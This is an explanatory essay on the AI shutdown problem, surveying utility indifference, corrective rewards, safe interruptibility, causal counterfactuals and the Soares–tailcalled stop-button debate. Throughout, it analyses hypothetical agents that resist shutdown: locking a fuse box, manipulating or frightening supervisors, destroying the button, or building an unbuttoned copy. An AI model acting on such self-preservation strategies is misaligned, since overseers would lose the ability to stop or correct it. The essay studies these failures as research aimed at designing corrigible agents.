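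Their example is a robot at a concert. At the entrance it gives wristbands to people it takes to be adults, and later it sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the attendees are adults, and a person's looks match their age group two times in three. Staff check one person in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes. If the robot adds up the rewards from both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband, for an expected reward of 0.99 per person. Giving wristbands only to people who look adult would earn about 0.50, because the other half couldn't buy a drink.

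Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward at the moment of the change. In its general form, it is the estimated future reward under the old goal and policy minus the estimated future reward under the new ones. For an agent that maximises reward $R$ up to time $t$ and $R'$ afterwards, it becomes

$$C = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is everything the agent has observed and done by the time of the payment. $V^*(R, h_{t+1})$ is the reward it could expect from then on if it kept pursuing the old goal $R$ as well as possible, and $V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$ is what it will get from the new goal $R'$ under its own policy $\pi_A$. The agent provably acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ after it.

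Before the change, the agent expects $V(R')$ from its new goal plus $V^*(R) - V(R')$ from the correction. The $V(R')$ terms cancel and leave $V^*(R)$, so only the old goal affects its choices. After the change, it has already received the correction and can influence only $R'$. At the concert, the robot at the entrance therefore no longer considers future drink sales. Giving everybody a wristband has an expected penalty of 1/200 per person, while judging by looks has an expected penalty of 1/300, so the robot judges by looks.

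The agent has no reason to keep the correction $C$, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep $C$.

One of the two values in the correction is easier to learn than the other. After the change, the agent pursues $R'$, so each run shows how well that goes. The same run never shows what the agent would have earned by continuing to pursue $R$. Other runs may show this if they reached a similar history and continued under the old goal. The warehouse log has no such run for a spill, so it is consistent with any value between 0 and 1 for the first term of $C$, which is the value of an uninterrupted spill day.

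This requirement is stricter than the one in Soares and colleagues' formula. Their bonus averages over the futures of an action in which the button is not pressed, and a few unusual days are enough to define it. By contrast, $V^*(R, h_{t+1})$ is the value of continuing from one particular history, including any spill the agent can see.

### How an error becomes an incentive

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model, so it can calculate $V^*$ for any history, including one in which nobody has ever let it continue. An agent that has to learn its model is not guaranteed to be able to do this. For such an agent, they say designers should calculate the correction using the agent's own estimate of the world rather than the true model.

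Let $m$ be the agent's own forecast of the value of carrying on, and suppose the payment brings its utility after a stop to $m + e$. If $p$ is the chance of a stop, the agent expects

$$(1-p)\,m + p\,(m+e) = m + pe.$$

The agent gains from making a stop more likely when $e$ is positive and less likely when $e$ is negative. An action that raises $p$ by $\delta$ but loses the agent $k$ in value is worth taking whenever $e\delta > k$. With an error of 0.1, the robot would give up as much as 0.05 of a day's value to raise the chance of a stop by 0.5. With an error of −0.1, it would give up the same amount to lower the chance by 0.5. This incentive can exist even when the compensation is exactly right, because it depends only on the gap between the compensation and the agent's own forecast.

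Such a gap could open if designers calculated the compensation from their own model, or if the agent learned more after they fixed the amount. For an uninterrupted spill day, the gap could be as large as 1. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, observes that if someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one creates a strict preference. His theorems show that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent with a preference about the button will act on that preference, and that a patient agent will accept losses early to influence a button press much later.

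If the compensation and the forecast come from the same model, $e$ is zero and the agent has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. But it still maximises $m$, and $m$ may be wrong. Suppose the robot estimates that an uninterrupted day on the spill route is worth 0.9, when the true figure is 0, and so prefers that route to the aisle worth 0.8. When supervisors stop it, the robot receives 0.9 with compensation. Nothing it observes contradicts the forecast, so it returns to the spill the next day. To an observer, it would appear to be trying to get itself stopped. Without compensation, it would have received 0.1 and learned to avoid the spill.

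### Learning through interruptions

An agent could avoid this trap if it sometimes carried on after a press and found out what happened. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out how often this must happen for certain learning algorithms. It also gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outdoors and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore seems to be worth 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside.

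Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, which leaves the rules of the task unchanged. Whether this is enough depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates a situation's value from the best action available in the next one, even if the agent does something else there. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa learn from an action it would have chosen without the interruption. Q-learning needs no such change, and Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate that the corrective reward for it is exactly zero.

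Neither algorithm can learn about actions that the agent never takes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore give the agent a probability $\theta$ of obeying once somebody has pressed the button. They require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own choices settle on the best-looking action and $\theta$ rises to 1. They prove that the following rates are enough:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad 0 < c, c' \le 1.$$

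Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it chooses at random when nobody interrupts it. With $k$ possible actions, it tries each one on the $n$th visit with a probability of at least $cc'/(kn)$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying any action. The proof also requires a finite world with bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and a way to get from every state to every other.

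This support condition lies between the two versions of overlap that statisticians use. It is weaker than strict overlap, which keeps the probability of each action above a fixed minimum, because here that probability may fall towards zero. But it requires more than a positive probability at every visit. If disobedience fell as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, an action could have a positive probability on every visit and still be taken only finitely many times.

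The condition also allows very slow learning. Suppose supervisors press the button at every spill, the robot can either stop or carry on, and both constants are 1. If carrying on doesn't currently look best, the guaranteed rate gives about 3.7 attempts at it in the first 1,000 spills and 7.2 in the first million. Meanwhile, the robot ignores about 19 of the first 100 presses. Lowering $c'$ to 0.01 reduces the ignored presses to about 0.2, but the guaranteed number of attempts in the first 1,000 spills falls to 0.04.

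The agent therefore gets its data by disobeying. This might be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but Orseau and Armstrong also mention interrupting a robot at the edge of a cliff, where ignoring a single press could destroy it. The convergence proof doesn't cover that case, because a robot that has fallen off a cliff can't get back to every other state.

Orseau and Armstrong's second result, for worlds with irreversible mistakes, concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run. It covers all deterministic worlds that a computer could simulate, but the guarantee is weaker: the agent's choices become nearly optimal on average for the situations it ends up in, which may be the result of an irreversible mistake. The probability of obeying at step $t$ is $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, so after a million steps the agent still ignores about 7% of button presses. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether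 this probability could rise faster without losing the guarantee of convergence. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies settings where people can interrupt several agents separately, and keeps the rule that the probability of obeying must start below 1 and rise towards it.

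## Proofs about rare events that stand in for a counterfactual

Corrective rewards compensate an agent for the work it would have done, so someone has to know the value of that work. Other methods instead make the reward depend on an event, often a very rare one, that stands in for the button press and that the agent cannot influence.

### Judging by a default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow. For the warehouse robot, rain is unriggable, but a press of the stop button is riggable because the robot can distract its supervisors. When a reward switches between two goals depending on a riggable event, the agent may try to bring about whichever outcome gives it more reward, as the concert robot did when it gave everybody a wristband.

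The policy counterfactual replaces such an event $X$ with another: that $X$ would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ from the start. After a history $h$, the probability of this substitute is

$$\sum_s \Pr[s \mid h]\,\Pr[X \mid s, \pi_0],$$

where $s$ runs over the possible starting states of the world. The first factor is what the agent has learned about the starting state, and the second is how often the default policy leads to $X$ from there. Neither depends on what the agent does next, so the substitute is unriggable.

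At the concert, the default policy could be to ask everybody for ID. Adults would then get wristbands and teenagers wouldn't, so the substitute event is that the customer is an adult. The robot never has to follow this policy, which would carry a penalty of 1 for every customer it bothered. It uses the policy only to score drinks, and Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it then gives wristbands and drinks to the customers it believes to be adults.

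The data requirement is fairly mild. Designers need to know where the default policy leads from each starting state, but they can choose a default they have already tried many times. For a stop button, a natural default is to leave the robot parked, which is safe to test even on spill days. But hardly anybody presses the stop button on a parked robot, so the substitute event would almost never happen, and the robot would have no reason to stop when somebody did press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against the method when people want actual control over the agent.

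### Two stand-in events

Their causal counterfactual lets the real event count. Let $X$ be a press of the button, $R_1$ the reward for shutting down and $R_0$ the reward for working. Designers choose two unriggable events, $W_1$ to stand in for a press and $W_0$ to stand in for no press, and give the agent

$$R = I(W_1)\,R_1 + I(W_0)\,R_0.$$

Each stand-in can be at most as likely as the event it represents, even under the policy that makes that event least likely:

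$$\Pr[W_1 \mid h] \le \min_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi[X \mid h], \qquad \Pr[W_0 \mid h] \le \min_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi[\text{not } X \mid h].$$

Each must also be statistically independent of the reward it multiplies. Finally, their combined probability has to stay above zero:

$$\Pr[W_1 \mid h] + \Pr[W_0 \mid h] > 0 \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

Under these conditions, an agent that sees a press is certain will maximise $R_1$, and one that sees a press is impossible will maximise $R_0$. Once a press is certain, "no press" has probability zero, so $W_0$ does too and its term disappears. Because $W_1$ is independent of $R_1$, the expected value of the other term is $\Pr[W_1 \mid h]$ times the expected value of $R_1$. The agent can't change the first factor, so it maximises the second.

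The last step fails if $\Pr[W_1 \mid h]$ is zero, because every policy then scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer shutting down to anything else. The third condition is a positivity condition that rules this out, and it must hold for every history the agent could encounter.

At the concert, the two stand-ins are staff checking a customer and finding an adult, and staff checking a customer and finding a teenager. Staff correct any wristband mistakes, so checked adults end up with a wristband and checked teenagers end up without one, whatever the robot did at the entrance. The reward for drinks now counts only for checked customers, so giving wristbands to teenagers no longer increases it. The robot decides who gets a wristband at the entrance by how old they look, and later serves whoever has one.

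Staff check only one customer in a hundred, but this is enough for positivity. Suppose the robot gives a wristband to somebody who looks adult and receives no penalty. The chance that this customer is an adult whom staff checked is 2/299, or about 0.7%. For somebody who looks younger, it is about 0.3%. These chances can't fall to zero, because the robot receives no signal when a check finds no mistake, so it can't be sure that nobody checked.

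Positivity would fail if staff stamped the hand of everyone they checked. The robot would see at the bar that 99 customers in 100 had no stamp, so it would know that neither stand-in had occurred for them. It would then earn no reward whether it served or refused them. Positivity therefore depends on what the agent can find out as well as on how often the checks happen.

### Acting as if something were impossible

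An agent that is paid only when a rare event occurs behaves as if the event were certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this precise under the name effective disbelief. Take an unriggable event $Z$, and give the agent a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens and its usual reward $R$ otherwise. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$c\,\Pr[Z \mid h] + \Pr[\text{not } Z \mid h]\; E_\pi[R \mid \text{not } Z, h].$$

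The policy affects only the last factor, the expected reward in a world where $Z$ never happens. So the agent makes the same choices as one that is convinced $Z$ is impossible. Similarly, someone whose payoff is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as would someone who is sure of tails.

If $Z$ is the event that staff don't check a customer, the concert robot acts as if staff check everyone. In that imagined concert, giving a wristband to a customer who looks adult leads to a penalty one time in three, refusing one leads to a penalty two times in three, and asking for ID always incurs a loss of 1. Going by looks has the lowest expected loss, and it happens to be the right policy for the real concert too.

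The penalty is essential because, if staff only corrected mistakes, the robot would have no reason to take care at the entrance. It plans for a world in which staff always correct the wristbands, so it could give one to every teenager without lowering its score. At the real concert, 99 in 100 of those teenagers would keep their wristbands.

### Infinite improbability drives

The stand-in has to be an event the agent cannot influence, because otherwise the agent can score well by counting on luck it is unlikely to have. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, gave the example of an agent that buys a lottery ticket and builds a device to press the button unless the ticket wins. The device works like the arm that pressed the button on tails. Fallenstein called it an infinite improbability drive, because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen.

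Armstrong replied that his original proposal used a random event to avoid this. Suppose the signal from the button travels along a wire that rarely fails, and only for reasons outside the agent's control. The agent changes its goal only if somebody presses the button and the signal arrives. Its compensation is then the value of continuing with its original goal in cases where somebody presses the button but the signal fails.

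In the coin example, where heads is worth 10 and tails 0, the unreliable wire makes the arm useless. A press after tails now earns the compensation for a press with a failed signal, which is 0 because the coin still shows tails. The score is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, the same as without the arm.

If the agent can tamper with the wire, the drive works again. The agent makes sure the button is always pressed and rigs the wire to fail only when its lottery ticket wins, so that the compensation is worth a jackpot.

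Fallenstein also noticed that the compensation is undefined for an action that rules out a press, because it averages over presses that never happen. One fix is to make the change of goal depend on whether the button and the random event match. If the event is independent of the button and both its outcomes are possible, a match and a mismatch each have a probability above zero, whatever the agent does to the button.

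This repair restores positivity, but the agent still behaves as if the signal always fails after a press. Fallenstein imagined the agent offering a businessperson a bet. The agent will press its own button, then hand over everything it owns if the signal arrives or receive ten times as much if the signal fails. The businessperson gladly accepts, knowing that the signal almost never fails. The agent is willing to bet because only the outcome in which the signal fails affects its score, even though it will almost certainly lose everything.

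### A die inside the button

Carey and Everitt trace causal indifference to Jessica Taylor, who examined in 2016 how a physical event could play the part of the *do* operator. In Taylor's design, a hidden three-sided die sits inside the button. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it blocks the button so that nobody can press it. With the same probability, it pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise it does nothing, and the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. With $U_N$ and $U_S$ again for normal and shutdown utility, it maximises

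$$U = q\,I(\text{blocked})\,U_N + (1-q)\,I(\text{pushed})\,U_S,$$

where $q$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Taylor mostly considers $q = 1/2$. Because the die is independent of everything else, the expected score is

$$\varepsilon\left(q\,E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + (1-q)\,E[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]\right).$$

Under this formula, the agent has no reason to press the button or prevent a press. It cares only about the cases in which the die controls the button, and in those cases nothing it does to the button or to its supervisors can change the button's position. Before the moment of decision, it gathers resources that would help with either goal and puts off choices that would favour one of them. Afterwards it looks at the button and pursues the matching goal, so people can still change what it does by pressing the button.

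If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the die does nothing in 99.8% of cases, and the agent ignores those cases. Changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as the rare cases stay the same, because $\varepsilon$ multiplies every score equally. Taylor found that this leads to two kinds of bad behaviour.

The agent accepts bad bets because the button's position is independent of what people want when the die controls it. Suppose supervisors try to press the button on half of all days, and somebody sells a ticket that pays 1 if the button's final position differs from the one the supervisors intended. This happens only if the die blocks a real attempt or pushes the button when nobody touched it, so the ticket is worth $0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.001$. But in the cases the agent cares about, the final position differs from the intended one half the time. If money is equally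 useful for both of its goals, the agent will pay up to 0.5 for the ticket.

The other failure is more dangerous. People who press a stop button and see nothing happen will try something else. In Taylor's example they use bombs, but warehouse supervisors would probably cut the power. Suppose a day is worth 0.8 if the robot works undisturbed and 0.1 if somebody cuts the power. The robot can lock the fuse box, which lowers the day's value by 0.05. Supervisors again want to stop it on half of all days. With a blocked button and an open fuse box, the average day is worth $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. With the fuse box locked, it is worth $0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75$. Half of the robot's score comes from days with a blocked button, so it locks the fuse box, even if doing so also lowers the value of days when the die pushes the button by 0.05.

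In reality, the die blocks a press that someone wants to make about once in 2,000 days, and the lock saves 0.7 on that day, an average of 0.00035 per day. The robot gives up more than a hundred times as much to prepare for that day. A more capable agent could, instead of locking a fuse box, manipulate its supervisors so that they wouldn't think of cutting the power. Designers could instruct people to do nothing if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic.

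### What people would otherwise have chosen

Armstrong saw the same difficulty with failed attempts to change an agent's goal. An agent that is indifferent between a successful attempt and a failed one has to plan for the failed one, in which people try again, use other means or panic. Designers want the agent to be indifferent between people choosing one goal and people choosing the other. Armstrong called his attempt to achieve this "stratified indifference".

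In his example, people will set an AI's goal to either $u$ or $v$, with equal probability. The AI holds a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the chosen utility to 1. If it loses, $u$ stays at 0 and $v$ at 0.5. When the AI doesn't interfere, its expected utility is 0.1 if people choose $u$ and $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ if they choose $v$, which averages to 0.325.

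Now suppose the AI can force people to choose $u$ if its ticket wins and $v$ if it loses. $u$ is worth 1 whenever people choose it. Compensation that raises the value of $v$ to the same level gives the AI a score of 1. A milder form of compensation, which weights each goal by its original probability of 0.5, gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Both scores are higher than 0.325, so the AI interferes.

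Stratified indifference sorts the possible worlds by what people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. In each world, it scores the AI by the goal people would have chosen, even if the AI's interference changed their actual choice. Where people would have chosen $u$, the AI's scheme leaves the average at 0.1. Where they would have chosen $v$, the scheme lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.5, because after a win the AI forces them to choose $u$ and spends the prize on $u$, so $v$ stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 1. The scheme therefore lowers the total to 0.3, so the AI leaves people alone.

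With this improvement, people lose real control over the AI. As Armstrong noted, the AI has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism by which people choose. Its objective depends on what they would have chosen if it had taken the default action, and it uses their actual choice only as evidence of that. If people would never switch off an idle machine, the AI can ignore the stop button, as it can with the policy counterfactual.

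### Indifference against sensible betting

A more general result suggests that bad bets are hard to avoid. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, considers two conditions on an agent with utility function $U$ and an event such as a shutdown. The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer the action with higher expected utility when two actions make the event equally likely. The weak indifference condition requires the agent to prefer action A to action B if A has higher expected utility both given that the event happens and given that it doesn't, so the agent will not give up utility just to change the event's probability.

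No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation unless its preferences are circular. In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is good at persuading kings to surrender, so the country he visits wins only 10% of the time. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
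|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting favours a bet on Southland, because 0.8 is more than 0.1. But sending that bet to Southland pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference favours sending it there. If the courier goes to Southland, sane betting favours a bet on Northland, and weak indifference then favours sending that bet to Northland, again to save the fee. The agent's ranking of the four plain actions is therefore circular. It would still be circular if the agent tossed a coin between the two best bets, though that would leave each country an even chance of winning.

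The proof assumes that both conditions hold in every possible decision problem, that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that $U$ gives different values to at least two outcomes. It doesn't show that a given agent will ever meet such a situation. Audere applies it to the utility indifference of Soares and colleagues, which satisfies weak indifference, so an agent using it must accept some terrible bets. For example, the agent would accept losing a million paperclips if somebody presses the button in exchange for gaining one if nobody does, however likely a press is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result, that no single reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of decision problems.

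It isn't obvious that designers should insist on either condition. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares agents that ignore their influence on how long they live to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, so he shouldn't pay. Weak indifference requires this reasoning, which overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad is criticising a training method that rewards agents for doing as well as possible within each lifespan while leaving its length to chance. Such an agent passes up the chance to extend its life even when the extra time would let it do far more good, and the loss has no upper limit. But a stop button design is meant to make the agent ignore its influence on whether the button is pressed, so some loss of this kind is probably acceptable.

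Sane betting has a worse problem, since it depends only on how likely a shutdown is, not on why. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful trials or by releasing a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. If people are equally unlikely to press the shutdown button either way and the virus works sooner, sane betting requires the AI to release the virus.

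### Why the concert works and the jammed button doesn't

The concert checks and Taylor's die both satisfy positivity, but only the die gives its agent a reason to fight its supervisors. The other two conditions for estimating a counterfactual explain the difference.

Staff choose whom to check at random, so checked customers are as likely to be adults as unchecked ones. Taylor's die is random too, so days with a blocked button start out like any other day. Exchangeability therefore holds in both cases.

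Consistency fails for the blocked button. Checking a customer's age doesn't change it, and age is what should decide whether the robot serves a drink, but blocking the button changes what people do next. "The button stays up" could describe a day when contented supervisors never touch it, or a day when frightened supervisors press it repeatedly and then run for the fuse box. The description is as vague as Zeus "gaining 20 kilograms", and on days when people want the robot to stop, the die produces only the second version. The independence condition in the causal counterfactual would exclude this case, because the blocked button itself affects how well the robot's work goes.

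The same gap remains in the warehouse log. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the die would let the robot carry on at about one spill in 1,000, so a long enough log would contain some spill days on which nothing stopped it at first. But tailcalled's $V_f$ term requires the value of a spill day on which nobody tries to stop the robot, and on all of these days somebody tried and failed. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would produce a hundred times as many such days, but the stop button would then fail one time in ten when people need it. Lowering $\varepsilon$ makes the button more reliable, but it probably also makes a failure more alarming, so the rare days would resemble ordinary ones even less.

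The reaction would disappear if people couldn't tell that the rare event had occurred. Erasure events, in which chance hides an AI's answer from everyone, come close to this because nobody has an answer to react to. But supervisors who press a stop button will notice that the robot is still driving.

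## Arguments from scenarios: objectives over what people might have wanted

In 2021, tailcalled proposed an objective that changes what people want, only inside a simulation, instead of changing what the stop button does. This avoids the problem that when a die jams the button, the person who pressed it still wants the robot to stop. The objective is $U = B_s + V_f$, where $B_s$ is whether the AI would stop if a human tried to press the button, and $V_f$ is how well it would do its ordinary job if no human tried. Nobody has proved much about this objective, and the arguments over it are mostly scenarios in which somebody imagines an agent with it and works out what the agent would do.

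### Training against replacement people

*Stop button* sketches a possible training procedure. Designers pick a situation and run the AI's policy through it in a learned world model, once with simulated people who want to stop the AI and once with people who don't. Training adjusts the policy to raise $B$ in the first run and $V$ in the second. One commenter couldn't follow the construction well enough to program it, so tailcalled described a version for a small grid world. In that version, the model of the person chooses moves to earn a reward, with many random moves mixed in, and designers replace the person by attaching a positive or negative reward to pressing the button.

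The AI can't see which people it has been given. In tailcalled's description, it behaves like an agent that is permanently 50% sure it should stop, takes people's behaviour as evidence about this, and assumes that it cannot influence that behaviour. It then has no reason to flatter or threaten people, but it does have reason to keep the button within reach and watch them closely. The replacement people's behaviour also has to cover the ways real people would try to press the button. Otherwise, a real supervisor might have to act in some very specific and unnatural way before the AI stopped, which was part of tailcalled's worry about behaviour outside the human range.

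To show what the formula rewards, tailcalled graded fourteen scenarios, including these:

| Scenario | $B_s$ | $V_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops a helpful AI, although anyone could | High | High |
| People like the AI so much that they destroy the button | Low | High |
| The AI turns people into paperclips before they can stop it | Low | High |
| People stop the AI, but its drones carry on and kill everyone | High | High |
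| Hostile aliens press the button, and the AI stops | High | Low |

The drones get full marks because $B$ covers only the AI that has the button. tailcalled listed this as a flaw and thought that a separate penalty on the AI's overall impact might fix it. Another flaw is that the AI never reasons that people will stop it if it behaves badly, because it treats their wishes as fixed. Anything else people want from it must therefore be part of $V$.

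### Monday and Tuesday

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, replied with a story about two days. On Monday, the AI learns that its work will be worth less than it expected, and less than the 1 it could get from $B$. It considers frightening people into pressing the button, but drops the idea because only wishes to press it that are imposed from outside count. On Tuesday, it starts building a machine to kill everyone, because that scores well under $V$, and people rush to stop it. The AI locks the doors, because their wish has an ordinary cause and so wasn't imposed from outside either. Soares couldn't see how one agent would disregard the wishes it causes on Monday and respect them on Tuesday.

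tailcalled answered that the policy never gets the chance to learn this distinction. In training, the AI does whatever its current policy recommends, including things that would alarm anyone, and at some point the simulation makes people want to stop it. A policy that locks the doors does badly in those runs, however good the people's reasons would have been. Frightening people on Monday gains nothing, because in training it never changes whether they go for the button.

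Soares then suggested that the AI might frighten people just to see what happens. Suppose the AI can score 1 if it knows whether it should stop, but only 0.9 if it has to stay ready for both cases. It will then give up to 0.1 of its score for a test that settles the question. Frightening people can serve as such a test, because if they reach for the button afterward, the simulation can't have suppressed their wish to stop the AI.

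This scenario exposed a mistake in the post. The post had proposed starting some runs with the original model of people, who react normally, and switching to the modified model partway through. The test would work in those runs. tailcalled said those runs should have started with people who don't want to stop the AI and switched later to people who do. Nobody would then react to a fright before the switch, so the AI would learn nothing from it.

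Soares next asked how the AI would treat the time before the switch. He imagined one coin toss that fixes people's initial wishes and a second, at an unknown later date, that fixes their wishes from then on and determines which goal counts. Suppose the AI expects the second toss with a half-life of one year. If somebody reaches for the button on the third day, the second toss has probably not happened, and the chance that the AI should stop rises only from 50% to 50.3%, so it would resist. After twenty years, the chance that the second toss hasn't happened is about one in a million, so the AI would give in.

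tailcalled avoided this by redefining the two cases. The subscript $s$ now covers every history in which somebody tries to press the button at some point, and $f$ only those in which nobody ever does. A single attempt then proves that the AI should stop. Soares thought it would still want to scare people, to bring out any wish to stop it as early as possible. tailcalled replied that frightened people might hide their intentions until they could act safely, so an easily reached button would reveal more. But tailcalled admitted that some tricks might work, such as pretending that the button was about to become unreachable so that anyone who wanted to press it would hurry.

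Another commenter expected the AI to destroy the button as soon as it was confident that nobody would want to use it, and tailcalled agreed that this would happen if the simulated runs were long enough to cover such plans. Soares also pointed out that the AI could build a copy of itself with no button, press its own button and let the copy pursue $V$. tailcalled accepted this but considered it outside the scope of the proposal.

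Soares gave some ground as well. He restated the idea as an agent that is certain its behaviour has no effect on people's wish to stop it, and that pursues $B$ if this wish ever passes some threshold and $V$ otherwise. He couldn't break that version in thirty seconds and said he had updated accordingly. He agreed that such an agent has no reason to deceive people about whether its goals conflict with theirs. It would still lose money to anyone who offered it bets on how people react to frightening behaviour. (tailcalled doubted the restatement for another reason: over an unlimited future somebody will almost certainly want to press the button, so the agent would press it immediately.)

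### Noticing that people react

Soares's main objection doesn't depend on any of these details. Throughout training, the designers set people's wishes from outside, but after training those wishes depend on what the AI does. A capable agent would find that ordinary physics explains everything it sees in training except why nobody minds what it is doing. Once real people responded to it, it could conclude that training was over. Its objective depends on which wish the designers imposed, and they would no longer be imposing one. Soares imagined the agent preparing for imposed wishes to return and preventing anybody from shutting it down in the meantime.

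tailcalled replied that training gives the AI no reason to develop the belief that people react to it, since every episode contradicts that belief. A neural network has room for exceptions, so it could learn how people behave in general and also learn that attempts to stop it follow different rules. Soares thought this expected too little of a capable system. Evolution never rewarded anybody for inventing condoms, he argued, but it did reward curiosity, problem-solving and a liking for sex, and people eventually combined them. An AI that learns to work out what is going on because this helps it make paperclips could apply the same skill to the odd behaviour of its operators.

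At first, tailcalled argued that real situations shouldn't count as unfamiliar because they would not be especially improbable under the training distribution. After a day's thought, tailcalled agreed that this was the wrong way to measure unfamiliarity and that the objection was stronger than it had first seemed. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Thirty heads in a row is the most probable sequence of thirty tosses, but a method that estimates the coin's bias from that sequence would give tails a probability of zero, even though the method works well on almost every other sequence.

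The remaining defence was that the AI stops soon after the first attempt to press the button, so it doesn't have time to collect much evidence. This seems too optimistic, because people's earlier reactions are also evidence. Warehouse supervisors who see the robot heading for a spill will probably shout, step back and phone a colleague before anyone touches a button, and the robot can learn from each of these reactions that its behaviour affects them.

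The simulation creates statistical overlap by supplying both people who try to stop the robot and people who don't, in any situation the designers choose, including spills. But the training runs have no supervisors whose wishes respond to the robot, just as the warehouse log has no supervisors who ignore a spill. The simulated outcomes for an ignored spill also still come from the world model, so the agent has to extrapolate twice, first from the log to the simulation and then from the simulation to the warehouse.

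More scenarios would not have settled the disagreement between Soares and tailcalled. One coherent scenario is enough to show that an objective permits something its designer didn't intend, just as two worlds with the same log are enough to prove that a quantity isn't identifiable. The drones and the test by fright both worked this way. But whether a network trained on such runs would learn a narrow exception or work out what the designers had done is a question about learning algorithms, and everything in the post is compatible with both outcomes. Soares's failure to break the restated version isn't strong evidence for that version, since he had only just thought of it and said he wouldn't be shocked if somebody found a way around it within five minutes.

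### Ten objections in a row

In December 2021, tailcalled published a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, which concedes that the objection is serious for anything more complicated than a stop button. It begins by admitting that the original formula was incomplete. People can want to stop an AI immediately or an hour from now, and the outcome may differ, so $B_s$ doesn't pick out a single quantity. tailcalled therefore averages over a distribution $\mathcal{S}$ of ways to want to stop the AI and a distribution $\mathcal{F}$ of ways not to:

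$$U = E_{s \sim \mathcal{S}}[B_s] + E_{f \sim \mathcal{F}}[V_f].$$

This makes "nobody tries to stop the AI" less vague, but the designers now have to choose the distributions, and their choice matters.

In this example, an AI plans the food for a meetup. In each training episode, a target dish, such as pizza or a vegetable stir-fry, is chosen at random. The simulated guests say they want that dish, at random moments and for random reasons, and the AI is rewarded if they get it. The AI can only learn the target dish from what the guests say, so it listens to them and has no reason to change their minds.

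Real guests don't speak at random moments. If the AI suggests chili con carne, a guest may immediately explain what is wrong with eating beef. One such remark could be a coincidence, but after several, the guests are probably reacting to the AI's suggestions. If so, their remarks aren't clues to a hidden dish, and the AI has no reason to follow them.

tailcalled's earlier answer had been that the AI would learn an exception for remarks about food. The follow-up argues that such an exception is probably a matter of degree, so enough evidence could override it. How much evidence this takes depends on how much reward the AI would lose in training by overriding the exception too readily.

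Suppose an imposed wish follows the AI's own suggestion by chance one time in ten, independently each time. The probability of ten such coincidences in a row is then

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}.$$

A policy could obey the guests until it has seen ten in a row and ignore them from then on. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, this policy's expected reward per ten-suggestion episode is at most $10^{-10}$ lower than that of a policy that always obeys. In a billion such episodes, the expected number with a run of ten is 0.1, so training would probably never penalise the policy.

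At a real meetup, where guests might respond to nine suggestions in ten, the probability of ten reactions in a row is about 35%. The objective therefore puts almost no weight on the ordinary world, in which people do react. Each reaction is also nine times as probable if guests respond to the AI as it is if they don't, so ten reactions multiply the odds that guests respond to it by about 3.5 billion. An AI that started with odds of a million to one against this would end up at about 3,500 to one in favour.

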